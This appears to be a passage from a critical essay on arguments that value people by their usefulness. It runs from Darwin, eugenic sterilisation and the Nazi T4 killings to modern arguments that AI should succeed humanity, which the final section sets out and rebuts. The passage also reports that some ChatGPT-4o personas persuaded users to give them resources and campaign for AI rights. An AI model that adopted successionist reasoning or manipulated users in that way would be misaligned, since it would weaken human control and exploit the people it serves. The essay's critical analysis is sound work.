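In the lines that follow, Darwin says that we could not suppress our sympathy, even if we had hard reasons to, "without deterioration in the noblest part of our nature". People who want to show that he favoured letting the weak die often leave these lines out. Darwin argues that a surgeon may harden himself because he is acting for his patient's good, but that neglecting the helpless on purpose would do great and certain harm now for a possible benefit later. He concluded that we must put up with the bad effects of the weak surviving, and he hoped that they would marry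 less often.

Darwin rejected a policy of neglecting the weak but accepted the premise that caring for them damages the population. He defended sympathy mainly by arguing that neglect would harm the people who practised it, and said little about what the helpless are owed. Later writers could keep his premise and dismiss his sympathy as sentimental.

### Peoples expected to die out

In *The Descent of Man*, Darwin also predicted that civilised races would "almost certainly exterminate, and replace, the savage races" within a few centuries. He was not recommending this, and the idea was older than his theory. Settlers and officials in Australia, New Zealand and North America had long said that the peoples they were displacing were bound to disappear.

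The forecast that Māori would die out had some basis, as their population fell from perhaps 100,000 when James Cook reached New Zealand in 1769 to about 42,000 in 1896. Isaac Featherston, a doctor and politician, reportedly said in the 1850s that the colonists' duty was to smooth down their dying pillow. A government that believed Māori were dying out had little reason to protect their land or pay for doctors to treat them, and settlers could see themselves as witnesses to a natural process.

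A committee of the British House of Commons had already answered this in 1837. After hearing evidence from several colonies, it blamed settlers' violence, the diseases and alcohol they brought, and their seizure of land to which the inhabitants had an "incontrovertible right". Governments could change these conditions. In New Zealand, the Māori doctors Māui Pōmare and Te Rangi Hīroa led campaigns for clean water, better housing and vaccination in the early 1900s. The Māori population recovered, and nearly 890,000 people identified as Māori in the 2023 census.

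Tasmania's colonists came closer to fulfilling the forecast. Several thousand Aboriginal people lived there when the British arrived in 1803. After a war with settlers, the government moved about 200 survivors to Flinders Island in the 1830s, and only 47 were left when it closed the settlement in 1847. Newspapers called Truganini, who died in 1876, the last of her people. But Aboriginal women had also had children with sealers on the nearby islands, and a century later their descendants still had to argue that their people had not died out.

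### Sterilisation in the United States

Darwin's cousin Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" in 1883 for improving humanity by influencing who has children. In 1907 Indiana passed the first law allowing compulsory sterilisation. By 1939 surgeons had sterilised more than 30,000 people in 29 American states, almost half of them in California, according to Disabled World's *Nazis, Sterilization and Deaths of People with Disabilities*. The total eventually passed 60,000.

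The US Supreme Court upheld Virginia's compulsory sterilisation law in *Buck v. Bell* (1927). State officials had chosen Carrie Buck, a young woman in a state institution, to test the new law. They said that she, her mother and her baby daughter Vivian were all feeble-minded. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, writing for eight of the nine judges, declared that "three generations of imbeciles are enough". He reasoned that the nation may ask its best citizens to die in war, so it may ask a smaller sacrifice of people who "already sap the strength of the State". He added that the principle behind compulsory vaccination was broad enough to cover sterilisation.

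Neither comparison works well. A country does not conscript soldiers on the grounds that they are worthless, and a vaccine protects the person who receives it. The legal historian Paul Lombardo later showed that Holmes also had the facts wrong. Carrie Buck had made normal progress at school. She became pregnant after a relative of her foster parents raped her, and the family then had her committed. The evidence against her daughter Vivian was largely a social worker's impression that, at about seven months old, she did not look quite normal. Vivian later made her school's honour roll and died of an illness at eight.

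Buck's lawyer, Irving Whitehead, was a friend of the institution's officials and hardly contested their evidence. But he warned in his brief that a "reign of doctors" would extend sterilisation to new classes of people, and perhaps to whole races. The Catholic Church also objected, and Pope Pius XI condemned compulsory sterilisation in 1930.

There was also a mathematical objection. Many eugenicists thought feeble-mindedness came from a single recessive gene, which affects only people who inherit it from both parents. Most copies of such a gene are in healthy carriers, whom the laws did not touch. If q is the gene's frequency and people mate at random, a share q² of the population is affected. Sterilising every affected person for n generations reduces the frequency to

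q / (1 + nq)

If one person in a hundred is affected, q is 0.1. Reducing this to one in a thousand takes about 22 generations, or more than 500 years, and reducing it to one in ten thousand takes 90. The geneticist Reginald Punnett published calculations of this kind in 1917. Ronald Fisher, a committed eugenicist, replied in 1924 that the early gains were still worthwhile, since the share affected would fall by 17% in the first generation. Fisher's arithmetic was correct, but there was no gene for "feeble-mindedness", a label that officials gave to people with many different conditions and to some, like Carrie Buck, with none.

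Germany carried sterilisation furthest. According to *Kallmann Syndrome*, the Weimar government drafted a sterilisation law in 1932, drawing partly on the American eugenicist Harry Laughlin, and the Nazis passed a compulsory version the next year. Gerrit Hohendorf estimates in *The Extermination of Mentally Ill and Handicapped People Under National Socialist Rule* (2016) that between 350,000 and 400,000 people were sterilised against their will.

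### The arithmetic of "life unworthy of life"

The German case for killing people judged useless predated the Nazi government. In 1895 a philosophy student, Adolf Jost, argued for a right to die that would end the suffering of the incurably ill and relieve society of lives it had no use for. In *Permitting the Destruction of Life Unworthy of Living* (1920), the jurist Karl Binding and the psychiatrist Alfred Hoche took this much further, asking whether some lives had permanently lost all value both for the people living them and for society.

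Binding's argument for permitting some killings combined welfare with usefulness. His strongest case was a dying patient in pain who asks for death, where the reason is the patient's own welfare. But he also wanted to permit the killing of people he called incurable idiots. He admitted that they did not find their lives unbearable, so his argument for killing them depended on usefulness alone. He said that their lives had no purpose and that they were a terrible burden on their families and on society.

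Binding contrasted the thousands of young men lying dead on the battlefields with the care that asylums gave their patients. But historians estimate that about 70,000 more patients died in the asylums during the war than would have died in peacetime, mostly from hunger and related diseases.

Hoche supplied the figures in *Die Freigabe der Vernichtung lebensunwerten Lebens* (German text, Project Gutenberg). He surveyed the asylums and found that care had cost an average of 1,300 marks per person a year before the post-war inflation. He estimated that the asylums held 20,000 to 30,000 "idiots" and assumed that each lived for fifty years. He did not calculate the total, but for 25,000 people it comes to 32.5 million marks a year, or more than 1.6 billion over fifty years. Hoche called these people "ballast existences" and compared Germany to a difficult expedition with no room for members at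 half or quarter strength.

The sum includes many people whom Hoche did not propose to kill. He meant to permit killing only the "mentally dead", people with no self-awareness and no emotional contact with anyone. In a footnote he reports that the asylums identified just 3,000 to 4,000 such patients. Their care cost about four to five million marks a year, between a fifth and a tenth of the amount his main text implies. Someone who accepted his reasoning but found the saving disappointing would have had a motive to widen the category.

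Binding and Hoche also disagreed about pity. Binding said that whoever carried out a killing must act from compassion. Hoche said that compassion for the mentally dead was a mistake because they did not suffer. If he was right, killing them could not relieve any suffering. He argued instead that someone without self-awareness can make no claim to life, so killing him violates no claim. Hoche cited Captain Scott's Antarctic expedition as an example of the spirit Germany needed, although the sick man on that expedition chose to walk out of the tent and freeze so that the others might live.

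The tract provoked considerable opposition. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton, in a chapter reproduced as PHDN's *Life Unworthy of Life*, judges that its thesis was far from a majority view among German doctors before 1933. But in the early 1920s, the head of a church home for disabled children in Saxony asked the children's parents whether they would agree to a painless death for their child if experts found the condition incurable. Hohendorf reports that 119 said yes and 43 said no.

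When Peter Singer lectured in Germany in 1989, protesters compared him with these writers. Like them, Singer gives weight to self-awareness, but he argues from welfare, not from what a person produces for the nation. The comparison is fairer as a warning about who gets to judge another person's quality of life. Harriet McBryde Johnson also raised this objection to Singer.

### Killing by registration form

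By the late 1920s Hitler was presenting the cost of caring for disabled people as a threat to German health, as the historian Paul Weindling describes. Under his government, schoolchildren met the argument in their arithmetic lessons. One problem quoted in Mother Jones' *The Forgotten History of Disabled Children Under Nazism* asked how many homes at 15,000 Reichsmarks each the state could have built for the price of a 6-million-mark asylum. (The answer is 400.)

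In October 1939 Hitler signed a note authorising selected doctors to grant a "mercy death" to incurable patients, and backdated it to 1 September, the day the war began. One programme killed about 5,000 disabled children, mostly with overdoses of sedatives. Another, called Aktion T4 after its Berlin address, Tiergartenstrasse 4, killed adult patients with carbon monoxide in six centres.

The planners decided how many people to kill before they had examined any. They estimated that ten of every thousand Germans needed psychiatric care and that five of those ten were in institutions. They decided that one of the five should die, which gave a target of 65,000 to 70,000. Asylums then filled in a one-page form for each patient. The form required a detailed description of the patient's productivity, according to German History in Documents and Images, which reproduces one. Three assessors looked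 at a copy and marked it with a red plus for death or a blue minus for life. They assessed more than 200,000 people this way and condemned about a third, according to *The registration form procedure*, a page on the victims' memorial website, T4-Denkmal.

Binding had proposed safeguards, and the programme abandoned nearly all of them.

| Binding's proposal, 1920 | Aktion T4, 1940–41 |
|---|---|
| The state never takes the initiative; a patient, relative, doctor or guardian applies | A central office in Berlin demands forms from the asylums |
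| Two doctors and a lawyer can examine the patient and hear witnesses | Doctors decide from the form, usually without seeing the patient |
| The panel must be unanimous | A senior assessor settles disagreements |
| A mother can object if she provides or pays for the care | Families receive a false cause of death |
| Nobody may be killed against their will to live | Staff sedate patients who resist |

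Researchers at Heidelberg examined more than 3,000 of the around 30,000 victims' files that came to light in East German archives after 1990. Patients judged incapable of productive work were up to eight times as likely to be killed as those judged capable of it, according to a history of the killings on the website JewishGen. Disruptive behaviour, a need for much nursing and a long stay also counted against patients. Whether an illness was hereditary made no measurable difference, although many historians had long assumed that the assessors were mainly trying to remove hereditary illness from the population.

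The organisers' own words support this explanation of the statistical link in the files, though the link could have other explanations. In March 1941 Philipp Bouhler and Karl Brandt, whom Hitler had put in charge, agreed to eliminate everyone who could not work productively even inside an asylum, not only the "mentally dead". Hoche had put that group at 3,000 to 4,000 people, but the criterion now covered anyone whose work the institution did not value. T4-Denkmal's *Exclusion of adults* explains that weaving mats or gluing bags was not enough. Most of the victims were women, largely because assessors rated their work below men's. Some asylum directors thought Berlin was looking for labourers, so they understated what their patients could do in order to keep them, which led to those patients being selected for killing.

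The historian Henry Friedlander argued that the killers had a racial aim and selected patients by heredity. But Holocaust Centre North's *The Ability to Work* points out that he also called the economic criterion the most important in deciding whether patients should die. His racial explanation is right about Jewish patients, whom the programme killed as a group whether or not they could work. For most other patients, usefulness seems to have determined whether they were killed.

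In 1945 American soldiers found T4's accounts in a locked filing cabinet at Hartheim, a castle near Linz where the programme had gassed 18,269 people. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Hartheim Register* shows a page listing 35,224 people as "disinfected" in 1940. The programme's total by August 1941 was 70,273. A statistician calculated that the state would save 885,439,800 Reichsmarks if each of them would otherwise have lived for ten more years. That is exactly 3.50 marks per person per day, counting 360 days to a year. He also itemised the food, worth about 142 million marks. He entered nothing for what the patients had lost, which a utilitarian would have had to count first.

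### Bishop von Galen's objection

On 3 August 1941 the Catholic bishop of Münster, Clemens August von Galen, denounced the killings from his pulpit. In *Excerpt from Bishop von Galen's Sermon* (1941), he says officials were listing patients as "unproductive members of the national community" and taking them away to be killed. He had reported this to the police and the public prosecutor as planned murder, because German law punished anyone who knew of such a plan and kept silent. He had heard nothing back.

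In a passage quoted in PEPED's *Extract 1* (2011), von Galen objected that officials were treating patients like an old machine that no longer runs, an incurably lame horse or a cow that gives no milk. He said that people may scrap machines and slaughter cattle, but that these patients were human beings and had not lost their right to live by becoming unproductive.

In a passage quoted in USHMM's *German bishop condemns the killing of people with disabilities*, he then warned what would follow once a country accepted that it may kill people for being "unproductive". Everyone who grew old and frail would be in danger, and so would workers who had ruined their health in the factories and soldiers who came home disabled. The warning appeals to his listeners' self-interest, much as the insurance argument does in theories of justice based on bargaining. It would not have moved anyone certain of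 never becoming unproductive, but few people in Münster in 1941 could be certain of that.

The warning about soldiers alarmed the government most. One propaganda official recommended hanging the bishop. Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, feared that the regime would then lose the support of Münster, and perhaps of all Westphalia, for the rest of the war. So the protest was effective partly because the regime needed the protesters, who could still work and fight, which gave them leverage that the patients lacked.

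Hitler stopped the gassing of asylum patients on 24 August. Historians disagree about how much credit von Galen deserves, since the programme had already reached its target. The killing continued by other means. Asylum staff starved patients or gave them overdoses, and between 1941 and 1943 T4 doctors selected for killing about 20,000 concentration camp prisoners who were too ill to work. Hohendorf estimates that some 300,000 mentally ill and disabled people died in all. The Swiss diplomat Benno Bättig, in his opening remarks to Bailer and Wetzel (2019), *Mass Murder of People with Disabilities and the Holocaust*, puts the figure at more than 200,000. Many of the programme's staff went on to run the death camps at Belzec, Sobibor and Treblinka.

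Von Galen did not protest on behalf of everyone the regime was killing. Six weeks after the sermon, he publicly endorsed the war against "Judeo-Bolshevism" in the East, where German units were shooting Jews and psychiatric patients.

### Was there a social Darwinist movement?

The term "social Darwinism" can make Spencer, the eugenicists and the Nazis look like a single tradition. The American historian Richard Hofstadter popularized the term in *Social Darwinism in American Thought* (1944), in which he argued that businessmen and conservative writers had used Darwin to defend ruthless competition. Robert Bannister looked for such people in *Social Darwinism: Science and Myth* (1979) and found very few. Industrialists mostly defended their wealth by appealing to religion, hard work or classical economics. Bannister concluded that reformers had largely invented social Darwinism as an insult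 for their opponents.

In a 2009 article on the origins of what he called the myth of social Darwinism, the economist Thomas Leonard argued that Hofstadter's label obscured progressive support for eugenics. Many American progressives who wanted the state to regulate business also wanted it to regulate breeding, and they supported sterilisation and immigration limits on eugenic grounds. Spencer, often cast as the main villain, distrusted the state too much to give it such powers. Sweden's experience fits Leonard's point, since doctors there sterilised about 63,000 people between the 1930s and the 1970s, mostly under Social Democratic governments that were building a welfare state.

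Mike Hawkins, in *Social Darwinism in European and American Thought* (1997), defends the term "social Darwinism" by defining it as a worldview in which biological laws govern human beings, population growth causes a struggle for resources, and inherited advantages spread as a result, shaping minds and societies as well as bodies. Many writers believed all this, whatever they called themselves. Hawkins accepts that the worldview does not imply any particular politics.

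Bannister argues persuasively that there was no organised movement, and Hawkins that there was a common pattern of thought. The political variety Hawkins describes is a problem for anyone who claims that evolution supports their side. The anarchist Peter Kropotkin argued in *Mutual Aid* (1902) that animals which cooperate survive best, and concluded that people could manage without a state. Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Darwin, became a socialist. He opposed letting officials decide who should have children and thought that women would choose better husbands once they no longer had to marry for money. David Starr Jordan, the first president of Stanford University, opposed war because he thought it killed the fittest young men and left the weak to breed. Binding similarly regretted the deaths of young men in war, but used that regret to attack the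 care of disabled people.

### Did Darwinism lead to Nazi crimes?

Richard Weikart argues in *From Darwin to Hitler* (2004) that Darwinism weakened the belief that every human life is sacred. If people differ from animals only by degree, and death drives progress, killing the unfit can look like helping nature along. He shows that several prominent German Darwinists reasoned this way, including the zoologist Ernst Haeckel, who praised the Spartans for killing sickly infants. Weikart thinks the Nazis would have lacked an important justification without Darwinism, but he does not claim that it made the Holocaust inevitable.

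Robert Richards replies in *Was Hitler a Darwinian?* (2013) that Hitler was not. He finds little sign that Hitler believed humans had descended from other animals. The racial theorists Hitler drew on included Arthur de Gobineau, who published before Darwin, and Houston Stewart Chamberlain, who rejected Darwin's theory. Under official guidelines issued in 1935, German libraries were to remove books that promoted "primitive Darwinism". Weikart answers that German schools kept teaching evolution under the Nazis and that Hitler constantly described history as a struggle for existence between races.

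Phrases about struggle are weak evidence of Darwin's influence, since people spoke of struggles between nations long before him. The killing of disabled people is better evidence, and it suggests that the reasons were mostly not biological. Hoche complains in passing that nobody had seriously tried to stop "defective" people from having children, but his main argument concerns the cost of care to a defeated country. The T4 assessors took almost no notice of heredity. The whole purpose of sterilisation, by contrast, was to change what the next generation inherited. Hohendorf thinks that racial hygiene and economic crisis together made the idea of sacrificing the weak more attractive to doctors and officials in the last years before Hitler. Darwinian ideas therefore seem to have helped make the killings thinkable, but not to have determined how the victims were chosen.

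Even if Weikart is right about the influence, this would not count against Darwin's theory, because what people did after reading about it does not affect whether species evolved by natural selection.

### Making people superfluous

In *The Origins of Totalitarianism* (1951), Hannah Arendt argues instead that the important step was political. In her account, nineteenth-century capitalism produced people it had no place for, and many of them went to the colonies. After the First World War, new states and new borders left millions without a country. These people had lost what Arendt calls the right to have rights, because no government considered itself responsible for them. She observes that their lives were in danger only at the end of this process, when it became clear that nobody would claim them. The Nazis stripped Jews of citizenship, tried to drive them abroad, and learned from other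 countries' closed borders that few governments wanted them.

On this view, somebody makes people superfluous by taking away their work, their legal standing and their ties to anyone who would object. An oppressed worker is better placed than a superfluous person because the oppressor wants to keep him. Arendt warned that the danger of being made superfluous would outlast the Nazis "if we continue to think of our world in utilitarian terms". She meant judging people by their usefulness, which utilitarian philosophers do not recommend.

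Her account fits the camps better than it fits T4. She stressed that the death camps made no economic sense, because they used up trains and manpower during a war and killed skilled workers whom the army wanted to keep. The T4 accountants, by contrast, thought they were saving money. The regime killed asylum patients because it considered them useless, but it had decided to kill Jews whether they were useful or not. Making oneself useful therefore protected some people only until those in power decided otherwise.

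This history shows that the argument is dangerous, but not that it always ends in killing. The United States and Sweden sterilised tens of thousands of people on similar grounds and never set up killing centres. In Germany, dictatorship, war and official secrecy also contributed to the killing. Emergency plans that treat nurses first also judge people partly by their usefulness, but they have not led to anything comparable, probably because they apply to a narrow task for a short time.

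The history also gives strong grounds for distrusting anyone who claims to know what other people are worth. Hoche said that doctors could identify the mentally dead with complete certainty. Binding admitted that a panel might sometimes be wrong, but argued that humanity loses so many members through error that one more hardly matters. People who judge the worth of others also tend to err in their own favor when they have something to gain. Settlers who expected Māori to vanish wanted their land, and the officials who called patients useless were trying to cut the cost of feeding them.

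But using an argument for terrible ends does not make its premises false. Caring for severely disabled people does cost money, and some patients in Hoche's asylums probably had no awareness of themselves. A careful defender of the worth claim could condemn the Nazis only for bad diagnoses and ask for more accurate ones. Someone who condemns Carrie Buck's sterilisation only because her daughter did well at school has no objection to sterilising a woman whose daughter did badly.

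## Evolutionary arguments for AI as humanity's successor

Eugenicists wanted some human beings to replace others. A small number of engineers and writers now argue that evolution is moving beyond human beings altogether, and that people should help AI take over or at least not try to stop it.

### Mind children

Predictions that machines will succeed humanity date back to at least 1863, four years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*. That year, the writer Samuel Butler wrote in a New Zealand newspaper that machines were evolving faster than animals and would one day treat people as people treat horses and dogs. He concluded, perhaps not quite seriously, that we should destroy every machine.

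The roboticist Hans Moravec made a similar forecast in *Mind Children* (1988) and welcomed it. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* quotes him calling future machines our progeny and "ourselves in more potent form". In *Robot* (1999) he wrote that we should give them every advantage and "bow out when we can no longer contribute", though he expected that tame machines would first look after people in retirement.

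Moravec's comparison of AIs to our children doesn't fully support his conclusion that humans should bow out when they can no longer contribute. Parents are usually glad when their children surpass them, but they don't owe it to their children to disappear, and they keep their homes even after they retire and no longer contribute anything.

The philosopher Nick Land makes a harsher argument in "Hell-Baked" (2015), where he accepts the label "social Darwinist", which hardly anyone else has wanted. He argues that only the merciless culling of populations has produced health, beauty and intelligence, so that "everything of value has been built in Hell". He adds that we are inside the Darwinian process and cannot judge it from outside.

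But culling also produced tapeworms, so when Land picks out health, beauty and intelligence as the valuable results, he is judging evolution's products by some standard other than survival. Our ability to judge evolved too, but that doesn't oblige us to approve of how it evolved, any more than someone with cruel parents has to approve of cruelty.

### The "will of the universe"

Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who posted online as "Based Beff Jezos", founded effective accelerationism, or e/acc, in 2022. He and his collaborators explain its basis in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, which credits Land with the idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

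1. Matter tends to rearrange itself so that it captures more free energy (energy that can do work) and turns it into entropy. This is dissipative adaptation, an idea from the physicist Jeremy England.
2. Things that copy themselves do this especially well, so evolution is a special case of the same tendency, and intelligence helps living things find more resources.
3. Companies and states compete for resources too, and under capitalism resources typically go to those that have utility for civilization.
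4. The universe therefore favours larger and smarter civilizations, which will have to leave biology behind to spread to the stars.
5. So we should speed this process up instead of trying to control it from above.

The first four steps describe what happens, and the fifth recommends something. Verdon and his collaborators connect the description to the recommendation by urging people to follow the "will of the universe", which makes a statistical tendency sound like a wish we ought to respect. A reader commenting on the notes imagined a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because her body will return useful nitrogen to the soil. Like natural selection, thermodynamics gives us no reason to build larger and smarter civilizations unless we already have reason to think they are good.

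The meaning of "utility" also shifts. It first means whatever helps a living thing survive and reproduce, then usefulness to civilization in step 3, and finally something that civilization should produce on an ever larger scale. None of these senses requires anyone to be better off. Automated mines and power stations that served only one another, for example, could capture enormous amounts of energy without making anyone happy.

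Step 3 resembles the claim that worth consists in usefulness, but it describes which organisations get resources, not who deserves them. Even as a description it is only roughly true, because markets direct resources to whatever people with money will pay for. Their spending is a fair guide to what is useful to people as long as most people have money. If AI did most of the work, resources would go mainly to whatever the owners of the machines would pay for.

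E/acc has a better argument against central control that doesn't rely on physics. Regulators see only part of a complicated economy, and their information is often late or wrong, so many independent experiments may find better uses for a new technology than a single plan would. This is a good reason to let people experiment, but experimentation works best when failures are small and others can learn from them. The argument therefore offers little support for an experiment that could end humanity.

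Verdon and his collaborators try to strengthen this argument with Fisher's theorem, which they take to show that a society adapts faster the more variance it has. But the theorem concerns only variance in fitness, which selection uses up. In the earlier example of types A and B, with fitnesses of 1.0 and 1.2, the variance falls from 0.01 to less than 0.005 within ten generations as B replaces A. If one AI design outcompeted everything else, it would destroy the variety that e/acc supporters say they want to keep.

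The notes say that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" and compare attachment to the human form with the belief that the Earth is the centre of the universe. But that belief was a mistake about where the planets are, and someone can want humanity to continue without being mistaken about any fact.

### What England's physics shows

*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* also claims more than England's theory supports. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, an essay that checks his derivation, finds no mistakes in it but doubts that it can predict much about life. England starts from a relation that the physicist Gavin Crooks published in 1999 for a system in contact with surroundings at a steady temperature:

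chance of the reverse process / chance of the process = e^(−S)

Here S is the entropy that the process releases into the surroundings, measured in units of Boltzmann's constant. When a 170-gram billiard ball rolling at 2 metres a second slows to a stop, its 0.34 joules of energy warm the table, and S is about 8 × 10¹⁹. The chance that the table's atoms will push the ball back the way it came is therefore e^(−8 × 10¹⁹), which is effectively zero.

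England uses a more general version to compare two states, J and K, that a system might reach from the same starting point while an outside source feeds it energy. Four things make J more likely than K:

- J is closer to thermal equilibrium, the state the system would settle into if nothing drove it.
- J turns back into the starting state more easily, which usually means that fewer complicated steps separate the two.
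- The system dissipates more work, on average, on its way to J.
- The amount it dissipates varies less between the different routes to J.

Dissipative adaptation is the tendency towards states that dissipate more work. It holds only if other factors are equal. Two of those factors, how close a state is to equilibrium and how easily it can be reversed, often make life less likely, because living things are complicated and far from equilibrium.

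Dissipation may not favour life much either. If a tree and its soil were sealed off so that only light and heat could pass through, the sunlight its leaves caught would eventually become heat, but so would sunlight that fell on bare ground. The Earth as a whole would also turn sunlight into heat if nothing lived on it. Mercury is lifeless but dissipates roughly as much as the Earth, because it gets between 4.6 and 10.6 times as much sunlight per square metre on a disc about a seventh of the size. A defender could point out that a forest absorbs more sunlight than sand does, but black rock also absorbs a lot without being intelligent.

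The theory also assumes that something outside the system drives energy through it. Sunlight does this for the Earth, but nothing we know of does it for the universe as a whole, so we cannot use the theory to infer what the universe favours.

If the tendency were a law that guaranteed the outcome, nobody would need to help it along. As the same essay points out, someone who falls out of an aeroplane doesn't choose whether to obey gravity. E/acc has to ask people to accelerate progress because they could choose not to.

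### Sutton's four steps

Richard Sutton shared the 2024 Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, for his work on reinforcement learning, in which machines learn by trial and error. His case for the inevitability of succession relies on politics and competition instead of thermodynamics. He gave it in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, published as Patel's *Richard Sutton*:

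1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single dominant point of view, and people don't agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence but will go on to superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that succession is inevitable, either to AI or to humans whom AI has enhanced. Patel accepted all four steps.

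Steps 2 and 3 are plausible unless people stop the research, so the argument depends heavily on whether they could. Countries can restrain themselves without a world government. For example, every country has joined the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. But industry was able to find substitutes for those chemicals, while a country that gave up superintelligence might see a rival build it. Step 1 is good evidence that stopping the research would be hard, but not that it would be impossible.

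Step 4 relies on Sutton's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. A system that is better at achieving goals will tend to gain resources if its goals require them, and human dominance over other animals supports this. But the goals determine who benefits. An AI that reliably pursued its owners' goals would gain resources for them, so the people who build AI have some influence over whether step 4 leads to succession.

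Even if all four steps are true, Sutton's conclusion is weaker than it sounds. His forecast would be correct if enhanced humans inherited the Earth, or if AI held most of the power and ordinary people lived comfortably with little power of their own.

Inevitability also doesn't make an outcome good. The sun will probably make the Earth uninhabitable in about a billion years, but that is no reason to look forward to it. An inevitable event can still happen sooner or later, and more or less gently. Kulveit complains that successionists often defend the modest claim that some form of succession might one day be desirable, then act as if they had shown that the form we are likely to get is good.

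### Should anyone be proud of it?

Sutton separates whether succession is inevitable from how people should feel about it. He encourages people to think positively about it, partly because understanding intelligence would complete a project that humans have pursued for thousands of years. He also describes succession from what he calls the point of view of the universe, in which dust formed stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now producing designed beings. People and other animals can copy themselves without understanding how they work, whereas people could understand designed minds and deliberately improve them. He thinks we should be proud to bring about this change.

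But a later stage isn't better just because it is later. A star, for example, isn't better off than the dust it formed from. The change from copying to design also weakens any appeal to natural selection, because designers would choose our successors, could choose differently, and would be responsible for the result. We also may not understand such minds well. Sutton expects the most capable systems to learn from their own experience, so nobody would have designed much of what they ended up knowing and doing.

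Sutton said we can choose to regard AIs as our offspring and celebrate their achievements, or to be horrified by them. Patel replied that kinship isn't reason enough to welcome AI successors, since the Nazis were human and we would still not want to hand power to a generation of them. Sutton said he was open to change because humanity's record was poor. Patel answered that Russians in the early 1900s were right to want change but should still have asked what kind the Bolsheviks were offering.

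Sutton's warning against entitlement is more convincing. He asks how much control one species on one planet should expect over the future, and he dislikes the attitude that we should always come first because we were here first. This is a fair objection to anyone who wants to dictate what happens in distant galaxies, but a poor one to people who only want to go on living where they are.

He also says that change should be voluntary, which is hard to reconcile with his first step. If nobody can coordinate humanity, nobody can ensure that succession happens only with people's consent, and competition would impose it on those who refused.

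### Faggella's worthy successor

Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, wants people to aim for a "worthy successor", an intelligence so capable and so morally valuable that we would gladly let it decide the future of life in our place. He doesn't assume that whatever wins the competition will be good, and he has called for international governance of advanced AI so that companies don't build an unworthy successor first. That is sensible, but it implies that we can't rely on competition to produce a worthy one.

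Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) reports the case he made to a symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Consciousness makes experience and moral value possible, and the universe may contain nothing rarer or more precious.
2. Humanity is like a torch that currently carries this flame.
3. AI could carry it much further, and could have blissful experiences and create kinds of value that we cannot imagine.
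4. If so, we should let AI take over, even if humanity goes extinct.

Under this argument, humans are a means to experience, not to output or growth. It is therefore closer to Shiller's argument from welfare than to e/acc, and it faces the same objection, that existing individuals matter and not only the experiences they contain.

The image of a torch also works against step 4, because one torch can light another without going out. The Milky Way contains at least a hundred billion stars, so AIs that left the solar system to humanity would give up only about a hundred-billionth of them. They could spread consciousness almost as far with us as without us. Faggella could answer that even this tiny share might hold a great deal of value, but he would then be asking people to die out for an improvement of a hundred-billionth, which is much less inspiring than keeping a flame from going out.

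Someone would also have to decide which AI was worthy, and an AI that wanted power would have good reason to seem so. Kulveit warns against confusing skill at persuasion with progress in moral philosophy. He points out that some personas of ChatGPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, persuaded users to give them resources and campaign for AI rights. Later systems, he says, will be more persuasive.

### Would selection favour minds that feel?

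E/acc dismisses the worry that our successors might be "zombies", highly intelligent beings with no conscious experience. Its notes claim, without giving evidence, that consciousness appears once intelligence passes a certain level and that unconscious minds would be at an evolutionary disadvantage.

Selection could just as well remove consciousness. Suppose that having experiences uses a little energy and doesn't improve a machine's work, so that conscious machines make 99 copies for every 100 that unconscious ones make. If the two kinds start in equal numbers, only about one machine in 23,000 will be conscious after a thousand rounds of copying. If consciousness instead gave machines an advantage of the same size, the unconscious ones would become equally rare. Nobody knows whether consciousness would help or hinder machines. Animals may have evolved feelings because brains had no more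 efficient way to solve certain problems, but engineers might find one.

In a related argument from 2004, the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested that play, art and love might survive only as long as they help minds compete, and that minds without them could eventually take over. Faggella can accept this argument, because he wants people to check that a successor is conscious. It is a bigger problem for e/acc, which has no plan for what to do if competition favours unconscious minds.

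### Who believes this?

Most of what we know about Larry Page's view comes from other people. According to Vox, he accused Elon Musk of speciesism in 2015. Torres (2026), in *The Profoundly Dangerous Intersection of AI Welfare and Utilitarian Ethics*, quotes the physicist Max Tegmark's summary of what he heard Page argue: that digital life is "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. This summary combines the forecast and the value judgement that Sutton keeps separate.

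Émile Torres, a philosopher who spent ten years in the movement they now attack, also describes Michael Druggan, who worked at Musk's AI company, xAI. Druggan wrote that we should build a worthy successor and accept our fate if it took the atoms in our bodies to build data centres. Musk fired him.

Despite the theme of the New York symposium, the people Sigal Samuel met there disagreed about what should happen to humanity. Some wanted to improve humans and keep the species going. A biologist wanted to merge humans with AI and let it direct its own evolution, and expected only a select group of people to survive. A researcher from a major AI company was content for nobody to survive, reasoning that AI had learned from human writing and something of the human spirit would live on. Not everyone called themselves a successionist. One speaker, the former congressman Brad Carson, wanted AI to remain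 a tool. Faggella told Carson that this was "probably the only room in the country" where most people disagreed with him.

E/acc also has wealthy supporters. The investor Marc Andreessen named its thinkers among his "patron saints", and Garry Tan, who runs the start-up programme Y Combinator, put "e/acc" in his social media profile and invested in Verdon's company. This is weak evidence that either man accepts the end of humanity, since many people use the slogan just to mean that they like technology and dislike regulation. In a passage of his manifesto that Kulveit quotes, Andreessen insists that we will always be "the masters of technology, not mastered by technology".

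Observers disagree about how common successionism is. Torres (2025), in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, calls the idea of replacing our species with autonomous AI wildly popular in Silicon Valley, citing the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, who says he meets many people in AI who think it would be good to wipe out humanity. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, writes after three weeks in San Francisco that the view doesn't seem common even there, though she had overheard people say that everyone could disappear if something better took our place. Both writers rely on impressions from conversations, and neither cites a survey.

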